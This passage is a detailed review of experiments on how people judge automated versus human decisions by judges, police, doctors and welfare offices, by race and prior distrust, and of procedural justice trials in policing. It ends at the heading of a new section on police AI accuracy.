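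Combining minority groups can hide such differences. The Police Foundation found that 50% of white Londoners and 46% of ethnic minority Londoners trusted the Metropolitan Police. Trust was 62% among Labour voters and 31% among Green voters, and the foundation concluded that politics mattered much more than ethnicity. But in MOPAC's survey, trust in the force was 6 points above average among Asian Londoners, 8 points below average among Black Londoners and 14 points below among those of mixed ethnicity. A police force that relied on a single average for all three groups could easily miss the lower trust among Black Londoners.

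## Experiments comparing human and automated decisions

The inheritance account predicts about the same algorithm penalty in trusting and distrustful communities, while the relief account predicts a smaller penalty, or none, in distrustful ones. Several experiments give weak evidence of a smaller penalty among people with reason to distrust the human decision-maker, but few establish that the groups differ.

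### How large the penalty is

In Fine and colleagues' experiment, half of the 1,800 participants read about a judge deciding bail and half about a judge passing sentence. The judge relied on expertise, an AI tool or both. Participants answered questions on five-point scales and picked words from a list to suit the story. The researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such as "biased".

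| The judge relied on | Legitimacy | Procedural justice | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

Relying entirely on AI lowered the judge's legitimacy score by 0.18 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The word score fell about three times as much, measured in standard deviations. The legitimacy score may have fallen less partly because most of its questions are about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and a single story is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a whole profession.

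*Artificial fairness?*, by Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, found lower trust in algorithmic decisions in policing too, but only for one of the two decisions it tested. In November 2020, the researchers gave 642 UK residents a story about either a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search some suspicious men or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a crime hot spot. The officer relied on either experience or an algorithm. Participants trusted the hot-spot decision much less when it came from the algorithm, with a gap of 0.60 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.85. For the stop and search, the gap was only 0.02.

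Across the two stories, the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), although the study's abstract says that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair. If the algorithm made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time. For the stop and search, participants rated the algorithm's decision as slightly fairer.

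This is surprising because survey respondents worry more about software that singles out people than about software that ranks places. But in the story, the sergeant had already noticed the men and made the final decision either way, so the algorithm may have looked like a second opinion. The sample included only 29 Black participants, too few to show whether they reacted differently.

The participants also read how the decision turned out, and this affected their trust more than whether an officer or an algorithm had made it. Trust was 0.46 higher when the search found something or crime fell, while the average gap between officer and algorithm was 0.31. But the experiment assigned the outcomes at random, and one successful search is weak evidence of how well a method works. A police force could win trust by publicising its successes even if its overall record was poor.

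### The penalty by race

In the experiment on judges, Black participants rated legitimacy higher (3.30) than white (3.21) or Hispanic participants (3.19) did. Fine and colleagues suggest that this is because communities that have suffered from bias in the courts are more open to AI. But these averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, and the interaction between race and the use of AI was not significant (p = 0.183).

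The result also shows the risk of using race as a stand-in for distrust. The prediction of relief applies to people who distrust human decision-makers. Black Americans as a group have less confidence in the courts than white Americans do, but Black participants in this sample gave higher procedural justice ratings than other participants did, even to judges who worked without AI. They may not have been the distrustful group that the prediction requires.

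For procedural justice, the effect of AI depended on race and the type of decision together. This three-way interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Subtracting the rating for AI alone from the rating for expertise alone gives each group's penalty:

| Decision | Black participants | Hispanic participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Sentencing | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
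| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Black participants had the largest penalty for bail and the smallest for sentencing, and the averages are almost the same for all three groups. The bail figures therefore count against citing the sentencing figures as evidence that Black Americans welcome AI in court. Part of the difference may come from who took part, because the researchers recruited separate samples for bail and sentencing instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other.

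One sentencing result fits the idea that Black participants would see AI as a relief from judges' discretion. They rated the judge who left everything to the AI as fairer (3.49) than the one who combined it with expertise (3.32). But they rated the judge who used no AI highest (3.59), and their ratings for bail followed the usual order. The experiment produced 18 such averages, each from about 100 people, so one or two are likely to look odd by chance.

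*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that minorities penalise algorithms less. In this experiment for RAND, an American research organisation, respondents considered decisions about employment and unemployment. They judged algorithms to be less fair, accurate and transparent than humans who made identical decisions. The gap was larger among non-Hispanic white respondents than among everyone else on all three measures.

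However, relief at escaping human prejudice does not explain this pattern very well. If it did, the difference between the groups should be clearest in their answers about bias, but there it was very small and in the opposite direction. The comparison also puts all minority respondents in a single category.

### Distrust measured directly

A better test also measures how much people distrust the human alternative. Lee and Rich (2021) did this for medicine in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, asking Black and white Americans how well they thought doctors and health workers treated people of their ethnic group. A week later, participants imagined sending photographs of their skin for cancer screening, were randomly assigned either a doctor or an AI as the examiner, and rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. The researchers split the final sample of 187 people at the median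 into low-mistrust and high-mistrust groups.

| Group | Trust in the doctor | Trust in the AI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

The penalty was statistically significant in the low-mistrust group but not in the high-mistrust group. Lee and Rich conclude that people with high mistrust saw the two decisions as equally trustworthy. This goes too far, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also analysed the groups separately and did not report testing whether the penalty differed between them.

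A rough test using the published standard errors shows that the difference between the two penalties is suggestive at best. A standard error measures how much an average would vary from sample to sample. If the four averages are independent, the standard error of the difference between the penalties is √(0.16² + 0.16² + 0.21² + 0.19²), or about 0.36. The difference is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is only about 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 1.16. The ratings for fairness give a similar result.

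If the contrast is real, it comes mostly from lower ratings for the doctor. Mistrustful participants trusted the doctor 0.77 points less than other participants did, and the AI 0.32 points less. The AI figure lies between the predictions of the two hypotheses. If mistrust of the doctor carried over fully to the AI (pure inheritance), trust in the AI would also have been 0.77 points lower, whereas if the AI offered relief from that mistrust, trust in it need not have been lower at all. Mistrustful participants can therefore show a smaller gap between trust in the doctor and trust in the AI while still trusting the AI less than other participants do.

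About 80% of the low-mistrust group was white and 73% of the high-mistrust group was Black, but the penalty did not differ significantly by race. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Doctors also differ from police officers in that patients can often choose another doctor.

Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, most of them with fairly high mistrust. Six, all of them Black, raised the possibility of bias in the AI before the researchers mentioned it. One wanted to know whose skin the developers had tested it on. Another six, half of them Black, thought an AI could not be unfair, and some of them saw it as a way around biased doctors. The same history of medical bias seems to have made some people hopeful and others worried. In an experiment that reports only averages, these reactions could cancel out and look like indifference.

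### Changing the human alternative

Researchers can also vary the official who is compared with the machine. Miller and Keiser (2021) did this with traffic enforcement in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*. According to *Humans or Machines*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, participants read a mock news story about a junction where drivers kept running the red light. The city could station an officer there 24 hours a day or install a camera at the same cost. Some participants also saw a photograph of the city's police force, in which the racial mix of the officers varied.

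Miller and Keiser found that Black participants were more likely to rate automated enforcement above police officers, on both fairness and preference, when shown a photograph of a police force that did not represent them. They found no such effect among white participants. This is probably the best experimental evidence that automation can appeal to people as relief from an unrepresentative force, because participants were randomly assigned which police force they saw.

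The evidence is still fairly limited. Participants compared the camera with the officer, so the photograph may have made the officer look worse without making the camera look better. A red-light camera applies a simple rule to every passing car, whereas a crime-prediction program ranks neighbourhoods using old police records, so people who prefer the camera to an officer would not necessarily accept the program.

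*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022) found different preferences in a study of welfare offices. Gaozhao and Wright recruited 970 Americans online in October 2020 for a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between pairs of options whose features vary at random. Each participant saw three pairs of reviewers who might check welfare applications. Each reviewer was either an algorithm or a government employee with a stated race and gender, and all had a stated number of years of training.

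Being human raised a reviewer's chance of selection by 10.3 percentage points overall, 16.6 points among Black participants and 11.6 among white participants. The group with more reason to distrust officials therefore preferred humans at least as strongly, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The standard error was 2.6 points for the whole sample and must be larger for each group, so the 5-point gap is less than 1.4 standard errors of the difference.

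Black participants clearly favoured Black officials over AI but showed no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. Gaozhao and Wright had expected them to prefer AI to officials of other races, as the relief explanation predicts, but found no evidence that they did. Other participants did not favour officials of their own race in the same way.

Participants also thought government employees were more likely than algorithms to apply equity, with 38% higher odds. They did not expect algorithms to be more consistent than employees. This weakens the usual argument that people who have faced arbitrary treatment will be relieved to have a machine decide because they will see it as applying the same rule to everyone.

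In both experiments, the race of the officials mattered to Black participants. The results differ on whether an unrepresentative office makes automation attractive or merely no worse than human decisions. The higher stakes in policing may explain some of the difference, since an encounter with an officer can turn violent, unlike a check of a welfare form. A police force that wanted to improve its standing could also hire more Black officers, and neither experiment's results suggest that software would help as much.

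### Reminders of past discrimination

Another way to study the effect of history is to remind people of it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, gave 716 Americans a story about a company whose hiring algorithm scored Black applicants lower than equally qualified white ones. Half of them first read two paragraphs about how employers have discriminated against Black applicants. Participants then rated the fairness of the algorithm's scores from −3 to 3. The study's regression results imply these averages:

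| Participants | Did not read about past discrimination | Read about it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 | −0.27 |
| All others | −1.56 | −1.17 | +0.39 |

Everyone thought the scores were unfair, but the history made white participants more critical of the algorithm and other participants less critical. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one directly tested whether the effect differed between the two groups, and the difference of about 0.66 points was statistically significant. Participants who were not white also became less likely to say that the company should stop using the algorithm. Their trust in it rose by 0.19 points, but this increase could be due to chance.

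Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of human prejudice can make a machine seem objective by comparison. If so, that impression was undeserved, because the participants had just read that the algorithm discriminated. An agency could exploit the effect by admitting how biased its staff used to be when it introduces a biased system.

This explanation is tentative. The study had no human recruiter for participants to rate, so it did not measure an algorithm penalty. The algorithm in the story discriminated specifically against Black applicants, but only 127 of the 344 non-white participants identified as Black. The researchers did find similar results with finer racial categories. Participants who believed most strongly in racial injustice judged the algorithm more harshly, but reading the history did not change the strength of that belief. A long-held belief in injustice may therefore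 affect judgments quite differently from a reminder a few minutes before a survey question.

### The agency that runs the software

The experiments so far compare a machine with a human. Inheritance also predicts that people will rate the same software differently when a different institution runs it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested this with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Three features of the story varied at random:

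- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police agency.
- The tool either predicted where crime would occur or reviewed cases for signs of misconduct by officers.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or said nothing about this.

Participants trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes and share personal data for the sheriff's tool. Support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. For both agencies, average support was slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

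Politics accounts for much of the effect. Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of the tool about 0.6 points more than the FBI's, while strong Democrats trusted it slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so participants may have taken the word "sheriff" as a sign of politics as well as distance. Schiff and colleagues did not break this result down by race, though a Black community with a long history of mistreatment by its local sheriff might well prefer the FBI.

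Compared with other participants, Black participants gave relatively less support to crime prediction than to software that looks for police misconduct. This fits the explanation based on reach, since crime prediction directs police towards residents, while the other tool monitors the police. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the other three outcomes, trust, willingness to pay taxes and willingness to share data, showed no significant difference. One barely significant result out of four is weak evidence. If the four outcomes were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19%. The outcomes are related, so the exact figure differs.

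Democrats felt much colder towards the police than Republicans did, yet they supported both tools more. Similarly, Black Canadians have low trust in police but high support for police AI. In both cases, the group's view of AI in general may affect its support more than its view of the police does.

An agency's admission that it did not yet have the expertise to use its tool properly made no detectable difference to participants' trust. This is the most important result for warranted trust, which should respond to such news by Jacovi and colleagues' test. Participants' trust did depend on which agency was in charge.

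People sometimes take competence into account. In the welfare experiment, a reviewer with five or six years of training was 29.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one with less than a year, nearly three times the advantage of being human. Those participants saw two reviewers side by side, while participants in the policing experiment read about only one agency. That agency also softened its admission that it lacked the resources by saying it hoped to have them in future. Residents might pay more attention to competence if they could see how their own police force compared with others.

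An institution's apparent confidence in a tool may also affect whether people trust it. Fine and colleagues found that participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was considerably stronger among Black participants than white participants. The researchers did not vary the judges' confidence at random, so people who liked AI may have assumed that judges did too. If the link is causal, judges have a responsibility not to endorse tools they haven't examined, because some defendants may trust a tool on the strength of a judge's endorsement.

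### From imagined cases to lived ones

Hypothetical cases let researchers change one factor while holding constant others that always accompany it in life. For example, they can describe the same software as used by a sheriff or by the FBI, a comparison no city could make in practice without residents noticing other differences. But participants in these experiments have nothing at stake. In an earlier study that Lee and Rich describe, people rated decisions that divided real resources among them, and they still considered an algorithm's allocation less fair than a human one. So the fairness penalty for algorithms also appears when the stakes are real, though its size could be very different among people who face jail or lose a benefit.

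The wording of a story can also create part of the penalty. The judge in the bail and sentencing stories relied on "expertise", a flattering description that a defendant whose hearing lasted two minutes might not accept. The skin-cancer experiment described the doctor and the AI identically, including their training on a large set of images. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out most of what patients value in a doctor. Participants who have met many judges or doctors may fill in missing details from memory, in which case their ratings partly reflect the people they have met.

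Many of the participants came from websites that pay people to complete online tasks. They are probably more comfortable with computers and data collection than the general population, and people who avoid institutions that keep records are unlikely to sign up. Gaozhao and Wright also removed 46 people whose internet connections appeared to be outside the United States or used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. This was a sensible way to exclude foreign participants, but it may also have excluded some Americans who were particularly worried about surveillance.

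These experiments differ from life mainly because each participant read only one or a few stories, while distrust of the police can build up over many years. Treyger and colleagues found that people who had read about more algorithmic decisions, especially ones they considered unfair, were more sceptical about what algorithms could achieve, so a few paragraphs could be enough to affect opinion. The experiments are therefore more useful for studying vicarious experience than direct experience, since most people will first learn about a wrongful face-recognition stop from the news or a neighbour. Unlike the stories in the experiments, though, a neighbour's account comes from someone they know, may be told more than once, and describes a stop on a street where they also walk.

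## Experiments on how officials and automated systems behave

Comparing a judge with an algorithm can show which one people prefer, but a court that has already bought the software also needs to know how to use it. Some experiments address this by varying how an authority behaves. Researchers have varied police behavior in real encounters with drivers and residents, but their experiments on software have mostly relied on people reading invented cases.

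### Scripts at the roadside

Police in Queensland, Australia, stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports that an ordinary stop took about 20 seconds and that officers said little beyond how to blow into the device. In *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 60 testing operations either to run as usual or to follow a script based on the four parts of procedural justice. Officers with the script explained the operation, talked about road deaths, invited questions, handed out a newsletter and thanked drivers for something they were doing right, such as wearing a seat belt.

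The script made drivers slightly more satisfied with the police (*d* = 0.18). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver from a scripted stop would be more satisfied than one from an ordinary stop about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. The script had a smaller effect on how far drivers said they complied with the police (*d* = 0.07). Drivers who heard it were also 1.24 times as likely as other drivers to say their views on drink-driving had changed.

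Few drivers returned the paper questionnaire, and those who did may view the police more favourably than most. The script probably didn't affect who replied, since the response rate was about the same with and without it. The questionnaire asked about the stop itself, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates the approach "Promising".

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the trial with all 20 of Scotland's road policing units during a five-week winter safety campaign. They matched the units in pairs and randomly chose which would use a checklist of key messages and a leaflet. Compared with drivers stopped by the other units, drivers who got the new treatment came to trust the officers less and were less satisfied with how they behaved. The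 treatment had no significant effect on trust in the police generally or on police legitimacy.

Scottish police are not allowed to carry out random breath tests, so they were stopping drivers for a wider range of safety reasons. Many officers already explained the stop and tried to build rapport. The Queensland script added conversation to stops that had involved very little, but the Scottish checklist may have made an existing conversation more stilted.

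In their presentation *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford add that legitimacy is harder to raise when it is already relatively high. That could explain why legitimacy didn't rise, but not why satisfaction fell. They also encountered problems with police culture and with how fairly officers felt their own organisation treated them. Scotland had merged its eight regional forces into one only months earlier, and officers who resent their managers may deliver the managers' messages less warmly.

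### Friendly visits in New Haven

Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019), in *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, tested police contact that involved no law enforcement. Uniformed officers in New Haven, Connecticut, made short, friendly visits to randomly chosen homes. A single visit improved residents' views of the police and their legitimacy, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Views also improved among people who had not already trusted the police, and the effect was, if anything, larger among nonwhite residents.

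This is encouraging evidence that people can still be reached despite a bad history. But a bad force could make friendly visits too, so the visits give residents little reason to change their minds about how officers make arrests or handle complaints. The researchers seem to agree. In the announcement from MIT Sloan, the business school where Rand works, they recommend such visits but warn that community policing "isn't going to end police brutality" or fix a lack of accountability.

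### Training officers for crime hot spots

Being considerate is harder for officers while they are looking for criminals. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested whether training could help at 120 hot spots, residential street segments with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the 28 officers received 40 hours of training, which included role-play and the historical reasons people distrust the police. The others received half a day on hot-spot tactics. Each group then patrolled its own randomly assigned hot spots for nine months. The first group had instructions to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the second concentrated on crime.

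Observers rode with officers on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public, without knowing which officers had the longer training. The researchers also surveyed residents before and after the nine months.

| Outcome | Effect of training (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness of officers' conduct, scored by observers | 0.39 | Yes |
| Disrespect by officers, scored by observers | −0.51 | Yes |
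| Residents' view that police treat people fairly | 0.10 | No |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy on their street | −0.11 | No |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy across the city | 0.11 | No |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | −0.47 | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police there use too much force | −0.34 | Yes |

Weisburd and colleagues analyzed these outcomes with one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the expected direction and so detect one more easily. With the more common two-tailed test, the result for excessive force would narrowly miss significance (p ≈ 0.06), but the result for harassment would still be significant (p ≈ 0.01).

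The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Residents may have seen less harassment because officers arrested fewer of their neighbours, rather than because the officers were more polite. The trial can't show which explanation is right. If the drop in arrests was the reason, more courteous face-recognition stops would achieve little while cameras increased the number of stops.

One possible reason legitimacy didn't rise is that the trained officers supplied only part of the policing at their hot spots, from about 49% of police time in Tucson to 61% in Houston. Residents still met untrained officers who answered emergency calls. If one rude officer cancels out the effect of several polite ones, training a few officers may not improve survey results for the whole street.

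The study reports results by city, not by race. Most of the residents surveyed in Cambridge were white, most in Houston were Black, and 40% in Tucson were Latino. The effects on perceived harassment and force did not differ significantly between the cities, but with 40 hot spots in each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pandemic forced the researchers to conduct Houston's second survey by telephone. It reached only 109 people, who were more likely to own their homes than those in the first survey. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether Black residents respond differently to better conduct.

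### From fair treatment to obeying the law

In the standard theory, fair treatment makes people see the police as legitimate, and this makes them more willing to obey the law. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have criticised the theory because the evidence for this chain is mostly correlational. (Telep later helped to run the hot-spot trial.)

*Beyond group engagement* (Pehrson, Devaney and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 819 young people in Northern Ireland, is typical of that evidence. Those who reported better encounters with officers tended to see the police as more legitimate, and those who saw the police as more legitimate were more inclined to cooperate and comply. But a teenager who already respects the law may be calmer when stopped, get better treatment as a result, remember it more kindly and break fewer laws anyway. The survey could therefore show the same pattern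 even if officers' conduct had no effect.

Tom Tyler responded with a 2017 article, asking in its title whether critics were making "a rush to judgment". Defenders of the theory can now cite experiments that support its first step. The New Haven visits raised perceived legitimacy. In a vignette-style experiment, *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, participants judged how police treated somebody else. Those in the fair version rated police legitimacy at 3.28 on average, against 2.80 in the unfair version, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

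That effect is much larger than the one the hot-spot trial found, perhaps because the experiment compared good conduct with bad, whereas the field trials compared ordinary conduct with somewhat better conduct. Unfair treatment may also damage legitimacy more than extra courtesy improves it, in which case police would gain more by preventing their worst encounters than by making the average one slightly better.

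The evidence for the second step, that legitimacy leads people to obey the law, is much weaker. The Queensland trial measured only what drivers said about their compliance. In the hot-spot trial, recorded crime was 14% lower on the trained officers' streets during the nine months, but residents' views of legitimacy barely changed. If the training did reduce crime, it probably worked in some other way. Over the following six months, crime was 10% lower on those streets, a difference that could be due to chance.

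Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings don't support the full chain and suggest that researchers reconsider both the theory and how they measure legitimacy. Nagin and Telep's criticism therefore still applies to compliance, and a police force shouldn't buy training or software on the promise that fairness will reduce crime.

### The same stop through different eyes

Officers could also improve their conduct without everyone noticing, because people may disagree about what counts as respectful. Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, hired 27 people to rate from 1 to 5 how respectfully Los Angeles police officers treated drivers in stops recorded by body-worn cameras. Five of the raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither background.

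The former officers and the people with a record both rated officers about half a point higher than the other residents did (0.53 and 0.55 points respectively). The raters' race, age and gender made no significant difference. The former officers also rated the drivers as more respectful, by 0.84 points, so they may have been more lenient in general.

Golazizian and colleagues conclude that experience of the justice system is the main influence on how people interpret respect. This is far too strong, because their group of formerly imprisoned people had only two members. The 190 ratings from those two show how they see traffic stops, but not how formerly imprisoned people in general do. If the result did hold more widely, low expectations could explain it. Someone used to rough treatment may rate a merely civil stop as respectful, so a high score would be a poor sign that the officer had behaved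 well.

The raters were also watching strangers on video. A driver who can't tell how the stop will end may judge the same words differently.

The small sample matters more because the researchers used the ratings to train a language model that predicts, from a transcript alone, how each group would score a stop. Police departments record more footage than anyone can watch, so such a model could help them find disrespectful stops, although it would miss disrespect shown only through tone of voice or facial expression. The model most accurately predicted the scores given to officers by raters with a record, with an average error of about 0.35 points, but there were only two such raters to learn from. If a department used the model to report what formerly imprisoned residents think of its officers, it would be presenting two people's opinions as a community's.

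### Explaining a decision or opening up the algorithm

A public agency can be open about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it or by explaining why it reached a particular decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested both with stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, and some of the effect extended to the official involved. But the results were not consistent across the two stories, and the fraud case gave the decision-maker more discretion.

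It makes sense that people prefer explanations. A claimant who learns that the software used her old address can send the new one, while most people could do nothing with the program's code. But an independent auditor may need the code to find out whether the software treats thousands of claimants fairly. An agency that offered only explanations, because they raise trust most, could leave others unable to check whether that trust is deserved.

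The type of explanation matters too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany stories about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a nursery place and a student applying for a master's course. Either a human or an automated system made the decision, and it came with one of five kinds of reasons:

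- no reason at all
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for such decisions
- the criteria and the facts that decided this case
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result

People rated decisions as fairer when the reasons given dealt with the individual case. Such reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, largely closing the gap between the two. A letter that only cites the regulations is therefore a poor substitute for telling a mother why her daughter didn't get a place.

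The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, so readers could assume they were accurate. Henning and Langenbach point out that it is practically impossible to say which inputs led to which output in some complex models. An agency could still print a specific, plausible reason, and the experiment suggests that people would then think better of the decision, though they would be right to do so only if the reason was the real one.

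### How much a human needs to do

Another common safeguard is to keep a human involved. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) varied how much the human did in stories about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. The procedures ranged from an official analysing the case alone to an algorithm making a final decision that nobody could override. Two procedures combined the official and the algorithm. In one, the official always analysed the case and also read the algorithm's assessment. In the other, the official had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes looked into the case.

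Participants rated the procedure that combined a full human analysis with an algorithm as the fairest, and the fully automated one as the least fair. They seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. The ratings differed partly because participants expected some procedures to be more accurate than others. The pattern was similar in all three settings, although participants rated human decisions as less fair in predictive policing than in the other two.

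People don't necessarily want agencies to abandon software. But participants thought a procedure in which the official seldom examined the case was about as fair as one in which the official did all the work without an algorithm. This is worrying because agencies could exploit it by adding a nominal human check, which costs much less than a real one. Participants read in the story how often the official would investigate, whereas a real claimant sees only that a named caseworker signed the letter and may assume that the caseworker read the file.

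### Identical words from a human and a chatbot

Whether people think they are talking to a human could also matter. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *'To whom am I speaking?'*, showed UK participants an online chat in which a woman reports either graffiti or a burglary to the police. The words were the same whether the operator was a human called Robin or a chatbot called Bobbybot. At the end, the operator either promised to send an officer or only recorded the crime.

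Participants rated the human's handling of the report as fairer by 0.32 standard deviations, and this preference was no stronger for burglary than for graffiti. The odds of a better rating for the clarity of the explanation were about 1.8 times as high for the human, although the explanations were identical. The odds of a better rating for basing the decision on the facts were about 1.5 times as high. This last difference is significant and is on the study's closest measure of neutrality, although the abstract reports no significant difference in neutrality.

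The difference could be partly due to which answers the researchers kept. They excluded 65 of the 320 people who read a chat with Robin, because those 65 thought Jane was talking to a machine. They excluded nobody from the chatbot group, because everyone in it identified the operator correctly. The remaining readers of Robin's chat may have been those who found it most natural, which would make the human look better. One in five readers mistook Robin for software, which also suggests that a police force gains little from employing human operators if it makes them write like chatbots.

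The preference fits the group-value model, and Bradford and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But they did not measure whether participants thought the chatbot was less able to recognise Jane as a member of the community. Their participants were also mostly white and were reading about Jane rather than reporting a crime themselves, so the experiment can't show whether someone who fears the police would rather report a crime to Bobbybot.

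Practical help mattered at least as much as whether the operator was a human or a chatbot. The odds of a better rating for the clarity of the explanation were about 2.6 times as high when the police promised to send an officer as when they only recorded the crime. People in a neighbourhood that feels under-protected may value a chatbot that gets an officer sent more than a human who only records the crime.

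### More trust and less control

An efficient system can make people trust the government more while making them feel they have less say over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the UK, who read stories about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some stories described how officials do the work now, and others described AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third set described the same benefits but added a warning that the government could become too dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

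Without a warning, the AI stories raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. They also increased participants' sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Each warning raised that sense to about 5.4 and reduced trust below its level in the stories about officials. After reading a warning, about two-thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

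The increase in trust may have little to do with AI. The stories about officials did not describe a similar improvement in service, so participants could have been responding to the prospect of faster decisions, whether by AI or by officials. One of the two trust questions was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A fairer comparison would describe officials as efficient as the AI.

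Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments win people over with efficiency and later lose them when the drawbacks become clear. They did not follow participants over time, so this remains a prediction, but their experiment does show that trust can respond to information about a system's faults. In the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, an agency's admission that it lacked expertise made no detectable difference to trust. The warnings in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment concerned what AI could do to citizens, and participants had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds, which may have made the warnings harder to ignore.

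If an agency's decisions can't be challenged, people are reasonable to trust it less when they learn this. The agency could say less about the problem, but only creating a way to appeal would give people a reason to trust it again.

### Real appeals, lasting effects and frequent stops

The hot-spot trial measured each part of procedural justice separately, which makes it possible to set the police evidence beside the evidence on software.

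| Part of procedural justice | Improvement in trained officers' conduct (*d*) | Closest experiment on automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.39 | Warning people that they may be unable to challenge a decision |
| Neutrality | 0.22 | Giving reasons for a decision, or access to the algorithm |
| Respect | 0.27 | Attributing the same polite chat to a human or a chatbot |
| Trustworthy motives | 0.16, possibly due to chance | None |

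Human involvement could belong in any of the first three rows. An official who reviews a case might listen to the person, notice a bias or show consideration, and the experiment on human involvement did not separate these effects. To test trustworthy motives, researchers would have to vary the authority's conduct, not the software's. For instance, they could compare number-plate readers whose records police may use for any purpose with readers whose records police may use only within a binding limit.

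None of these experiments let anyone actually appeal an automated decision. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier work in which a right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer, but the participants in that work only imagined the hearing. Real appeals take time, and many people lose them or give up, so the right to appeal might mainly reassure people who never need to use it.

There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. The New Haven study followed residents for three weeks. The hot-spot trial surveyed residents after nine months of patrols but did not survey them again to check whether they still perceived less harassment. The experiments on software measured opinions within minutes, but a claimant who approves of a clear letter may feel differently if her payment is late.

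These experiments also largely leave out people who have a lot of contact with the police. The roadside trials studied ordinary motorists, and the New Haven officers visited people at home. The hot-spot trial came closest to including them, but it surveyed only residents who had lived on their street for at least three months, so it missed people who move often or have no home. The review *Police stops to reduce crime* found that stopping pedestrians tends to worsen their attitudes towards the police and the law. People who are stopped often may not care that an officer explains the stop better.

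A benefits office could fill several of these gaps with one trial. When its software flagged a claim, the office would randomly assign the claimant to receive the standard letter, a letter with specific reasons, or the reasons and a call from a caseworker who could clear the flag before the payment stopped. Researchers would ask claimants about trust after a week and again after a year, and count how many payments the office had wrongly stopped in each group. This would show whether any increase in trust from the calls came with fewer wrongly stopped payments.

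## The measured record of police AI in use

For most residents, the best evidence of how a police AI system behaves is its test results, counts of alerts and stops, and whatever courts, inspectors or reporters have uncovered. A useful record would show how often the system is wrong, who bears the consequences, what police disclosed, and what they changed after a mistake. Few systems have a record this complete, and some of the most quoted figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

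### How accurate software can produce mostly wrong alerts

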